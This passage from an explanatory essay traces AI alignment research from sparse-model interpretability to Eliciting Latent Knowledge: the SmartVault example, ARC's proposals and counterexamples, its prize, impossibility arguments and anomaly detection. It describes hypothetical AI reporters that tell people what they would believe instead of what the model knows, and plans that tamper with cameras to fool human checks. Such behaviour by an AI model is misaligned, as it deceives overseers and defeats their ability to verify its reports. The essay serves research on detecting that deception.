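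This is not yet design in Flint's sense, because training found the circuits and the researchers came up with the stories explaining them afterwards. That took about a day's work for each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had picked because they looked simple. The inefficiency of sparse models also supports Christiano's side of the argument. A model of a given size is less capable when more of its weights are zero, and Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are extremely inefficient and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have early results from linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary model to help explain it, in which case the sparse model would not have to compete with ordinary ones.

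Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated some of the storytelling. They set a single weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when that weight matters. To score a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applies and measured how much of the damage this undid:

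recovery(f) = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

CE₀ is the original model's prediction error, CE_f is the error with the weight restored only where f applies, and ΔCE is the increase in error from removing the weight completely. They also restored the weight only where f does *not* apply, and called the result inverse(f). A good rule has high recovery and low inverse, so its score is the smaller of recovery(f) and 1 − inverse(f). A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to at most half of the text.

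On fresh text, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and for 9.6% of those from a second sparse model. The figure was 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same architecture as the second, and 0.4% for another ordinary model. This procedure searches for stories, which Flint thought couldn't work. It avoids his objection by scoring each story on what happens when the weight is removed. However, the stories describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and most of the nonzero weights have no story that passes.

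Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also mention Tracr, a tool from 2023 that compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. With Tracr, the story of how the network works does come first, and the network works because of it. But somebody has to know how to write the program, and when Flint wrote, nobody knew how to write one that could tell cats from dogs, let alone one that could read Alice's mind.

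## How did the problem become Eliciting Latent Knowledge?

The problem got its new name in December 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Christiano was by then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on aligning future machine learning systems. The main link to his 2020 work is a short post he wrote earlier in 2021.

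Suppose developers train one AI system both to do a useful job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. For the second task, they use only questions that people can answer reliably. Christiano called this the naive training strategy. If the system bought a stock because it expected a merger, he wanted it to tell people about the merger. It would do so if it learned the intended policy, but it might instead learn what he had called the instrumental policy in *Inaccessible Information*.

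Christiano had mostly avoided the naive strategy because he feared it would produce the instrumental policy. But many of the optimistic machine learning researchers he had met expected some version of it to work. He also came to think that his own more elaborate methods might need a neural network to translate a model's thoughts into human language, which would bring back many of the same difficulties. Other alignment researchers thought the whole project was hopeless, and Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which it was hard before agreeing with them.

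Christiano and colleagues also describe how he came to focus on ontology identification, the task of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones. He had worried that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals, and had looked for ways to learn what such an agent would know without building it. But people might not understand that knowledge once they had it. The ELK report gives researchers at MIRI significant credit for studying this problem much earlier. Flint's reply is not part of this account, so it is safer to treat it and ELK as parallel responses to the same problem.

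### The diamond in the SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with cameras, other sensors and many moving parts. Nobody can work out by hand how to operate the parts against a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. Its central component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

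A bad plan can still produce a good-looking video, for example by swapping the diamond for a fake or putting a picture of it in front of the camera. Developers could install more sensors, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on this, since a sufficiently capable system might get around those too. They would rather ask the predictor what is going on. If it correctly predicts that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, something inside it must represent the hacking.

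The reporter answers questions. It is a second output attached to the predictor, and it can use everything the predictor has computed about the situation. Developers train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that its answers will stay honest in complicated ones.

Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds whatever inside the predictor represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator would find the point where the diamond is and report which of these places contains it. The human simulator takes only the actions and the videos from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.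 The two give the same answers until a video fools people into believing the diamond is safe, when the human simulator reports that belief and the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

Experiments give some support to the worry about relying on easy cases. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) found that no technique tested, including ones that generalize from easy questions to hard ones, worked reliably on three realistic challenges.

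### What changed after 2020

The predictor corresponds to Christiano's M, the direct translator to M\*, and the human simulator to BAD, but not all of these matches are exact. M\* includes M, so its actual counterpart is the predictor and the direct translator together.

Unlike the human simulator, BAD changes whenever developers change the loss function. When the loss rewards agreement with human judgments, BAD is the human simulator. If developers also penalize slow answers, the human simulator may no longer score best, and a skeptic has to come up with another bad reporter. This makes ELK easier to work on, because researchers can try to rule out one bad reporter at a time.

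The argument about simplicity also changed. In 2020 Christiano thought BAD might be simpler than M\* because it reused M's ability to predict. In the ELK report, the human simulator initially looks more complicated, because it has to model how a person reasons, while the direct translator only has to locate some concepts. But a person's reasoning doesn't get more complicated as predictors grow. If a predictor's model of the world is much larger and stranger than ours, translating it could become more complicated than simulating a person. A complexity penalty might therefore select the direct translator for a weak predictor but the human simulator for a strong one.

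Christiano and colleagues also chose easier questions. In 2020 a commenter had objected that there may be no definite truth about what Alice is thinking. The ELK report avoids this problem by counting only cases where the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question even though it knows the right one. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake counts as theft, but the report sets aside borderline cases such as replacing the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon over many years. They think the straightforward questions may be enough for safety, because if people can find out whether they are really alive and well, rather than just looking that way on camera, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

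### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC worked on ELK through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, because ARC wanted a strategy that works however the predictor reaches its predictions.

One of the builder's strategies relies on the predictor having to determine what happens to the diamond before it can determine what the camera will record. The direct translator needs only the values from the first step, while the human simulator needs the finished video. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation used to produce the internal values it reads. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the earliest values and redo the predictor's work itself.

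The breaker replies with a scenario in which a robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera shows a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undetermined. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This reporter stops at the tampering and reports that the diamond is safe. If the shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty will favor it.

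Christiano still gave about even odds that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then asked the public for ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and said that worst-case failures might or might not come up in practice. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

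ARC gave prizes to proposals that it thought survived every counterexample published so far, and then published new counterexamples to them. For example, several entrants developed an idea from Christiano's 2020 list, that weak models may start out honest. They proposed training a series of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors, with each reporter only slightly different from the last. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually begins to use a second, completely different way of predicting. An honest reporter would suddenly have to translate that as well, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and dishonest about the rest.

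ARC was surprised by the quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

### Is it enough to read the internal state?

ELK agrees with half of Flint's 2020 conclusion. Christiano and colleagues write that using "information beyond the behavior seems necessary". The penalty on computation is an attempt to use such information, since it scores how a reporter reaches its answers. But developers would still find the reporter by search.

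Access to the predictor's internal state doesn't make a reporter honest. The human simulator has the same access but uses only the actions and the videos. People who inspect the predictor themselves have a similar problem. They might find a neuron that is active when the diamond is in the room, but they would need to make sure it doesn't represent a human *believing* that the diamond is there. In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, and a reporter could easily make up the structure that researchers hope to find.

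Christiano and colleagues therefore think that interpretability and training a reporter are closely related. If researchers had an exact rule for telling correct interpretations from incorrect ones, they could use it to score reporters or to automate interpretability. This is a good reply to Flint, who also needs a way to tell whether an account of a system is accurate. It doesn't fully answer him, because someone who takes a system apart may recognize a correct account without first writing down a rule.

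One forum writer suggested a compromise: training the reporter on the work of interpretability experts. The reporter would learn how experts interpret pieces of a predictor, as well as what people conclude from a video. It would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

### From one new answer to all of them

Flint was working on a related argument around this time, according to a forum comment based on conversations with him. In 2022 a write-up responding to ARC's request for feedback developed such an argument in detail. It suggested that probably nobody can automate ontology identification using only a limited set of easy examples.

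They consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and an easy set of cases that people can answer perfectly. An automated ontology identifier takes a suitable predictor and labeled examples from the easy set, and produces a reporter. It must satisfy two guarantees:

- **Safety:** the reporter never answers YES when the truth is NO, though it may answer NO when the truth is YES.
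- **Generalization:** the reporter answers YES to at least one case outside the easy set.

Together, these guarantees are enough to find every answer, even though each round is only guaranteed to find one new YES. The safety guarantee means the new YES must be correct, so developers can add that case to the easy set, train another predictor and run the identifier again. Suppose there are 100 cases, the true answer is YES in 60 of them, and people know 10 of those 60 at the start. After *n* rounds they know at least 10 + *n*, until they reach 60. Finding every YES therefore takes at most 50 rounds, and the remaining cases are all NO.

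With infinitely many cases, this process might never finish. A commenter imagined a program that classifies essays and learns in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end. It keeps improving forever but never learns to ignore all the blank spaces, let alone to classify essays perfectly. The write-up had not shown that its process always finishes.

They found the result hard to believe because they think extending a concept to unfamiliar cases depends on our values. In one of their examples, the organizers of a paragliding event divide pilots into licensed and unlicensed, and then a very experienced foreign pilot arrives without the local license. Which group the pilot belongs in depends on what the organizers wanted the distinction for, and the facts about the pilot alone don't settle it. An identifier that could classify every such case would need a great deal of information about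 people's values, even though its examples contained only factual questions.

A sharper example came up in the comments. A robotic surgeon plans to turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would be in perfect order, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Would the dog be healthy after the operation? Nobody would object if the surgeon merely moved or rotated the dog, or if it mirrored a diamond. The person who gave the example concluded that a system would have to know what we value about dogs and diamonds to tell which changes matter.

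This is less of a problem for ELK than it seems. The owner could ask whether the dog will be able to eat, which the example's author acknowledged is a factual question with a clear answer. But an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules won't think to ask. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that can alert people when something looks normal for an abnormal reason, even if it can't explain the reason. That would be enough to make the owner suspicious, although the reporter would still need a way to determine which reasons are abnormal.

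Several commenters criticized the repeated rounds. If each round is 99% safe and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false YES in 50 rounds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Later rounds would treat that mistake as a fact. A defender of the write-up agreed that perfect safety was too much to ask, and suggested training several reporters on different kinds of sensor data and accepting a YES only when they all agree. But reporters that learn from the same examples may make the same mistakes, and one commenter constructed an infinite family of 99% reliable predictors that are no more reliable together than alone. Requiring agreement could also rule out the one new YES that each round needs.

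Others objected that the rounds can't create information, since people could learn just as much by drawing the best possible inference from the original examples once. The defender accepted this, and explained that the write-up presents the repeated rounds as an absurd consequence of the two guarantees, not as a method to use. But this consequence doesn't prove a contradiction. The original examples might contain enough information to settle every case, and the rounds might just be steps in a long calculation. New predictors trained on new sensor data could also add information that the examples lack.

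Another commenter asked why a reporter has to answer every case, when it could label strange cases ambiguous and the system could look for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe. The write-up answers that knowing when to label a case ambiguous also requires knowing our values, because a reporter has to recognize that mirror-imaging a dog is strange and rotating it is not. A very cautious reporter could refuse both, but it would reject many useful plans, and developers might prefer a less careful competitor.

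The argument's weakest point is probably the generalization guarantee. It has to hold again each time the easy set is enlarged, and one commenter pointed out that a solution to ELK doesn't need this. In the example with 100 cases, an identifier that got from 10 correct answers to 40 and then stopped would be very useful without resolving the strangest cases. The write-up does not include a formal proof of impossibility, and it says that either part of its argument could be mistaken. Even a proof would leave people free to study a model piece by piece and find their concepts in it themselves, which is roughly what Flint had recommended.

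### ARC's work since the prize

In November 2022 Christiano described a new approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it predicts the same picture for a different reason, such as tampering, people should be suspicious. This approach requires a way to identify the reason for a prediction, but may not require translating every concept the predictor uses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried the idea on gliders, patterns that move across the grid in a simple simulation called the Game of Life. By 2024, ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

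In a 2025 post excerpted by Longterm Wiki, an ARC researcher wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest since the researcher first interned there in 2022. The talk *Low probability estimation* explains the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that guides the newer work. Developers usually estimate how often a model does something by running it on random inputs. If they can run it only 10,000 times and it misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs, they may well see no misbehavior. The conjecture is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the model's internal structure can estimate it at least as well. ARC turned to small networks with random weights to study this. These networks have not learned anything, so the work is still far from eliciting what a trained model knows.

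In 2026 the Alignment Research Center described its current research as theoretical work on formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives only its author's views, describes the hoped-for method. Researchers would watch a model during training, detect structure as training adds it, and use that structure to improve estimates of what the model will do. This partly resembles Flint's wish for an explanation that develops alongside the system it explains. However, training would still build the system, and the explanation would support calculations, whether or not a person could read it.
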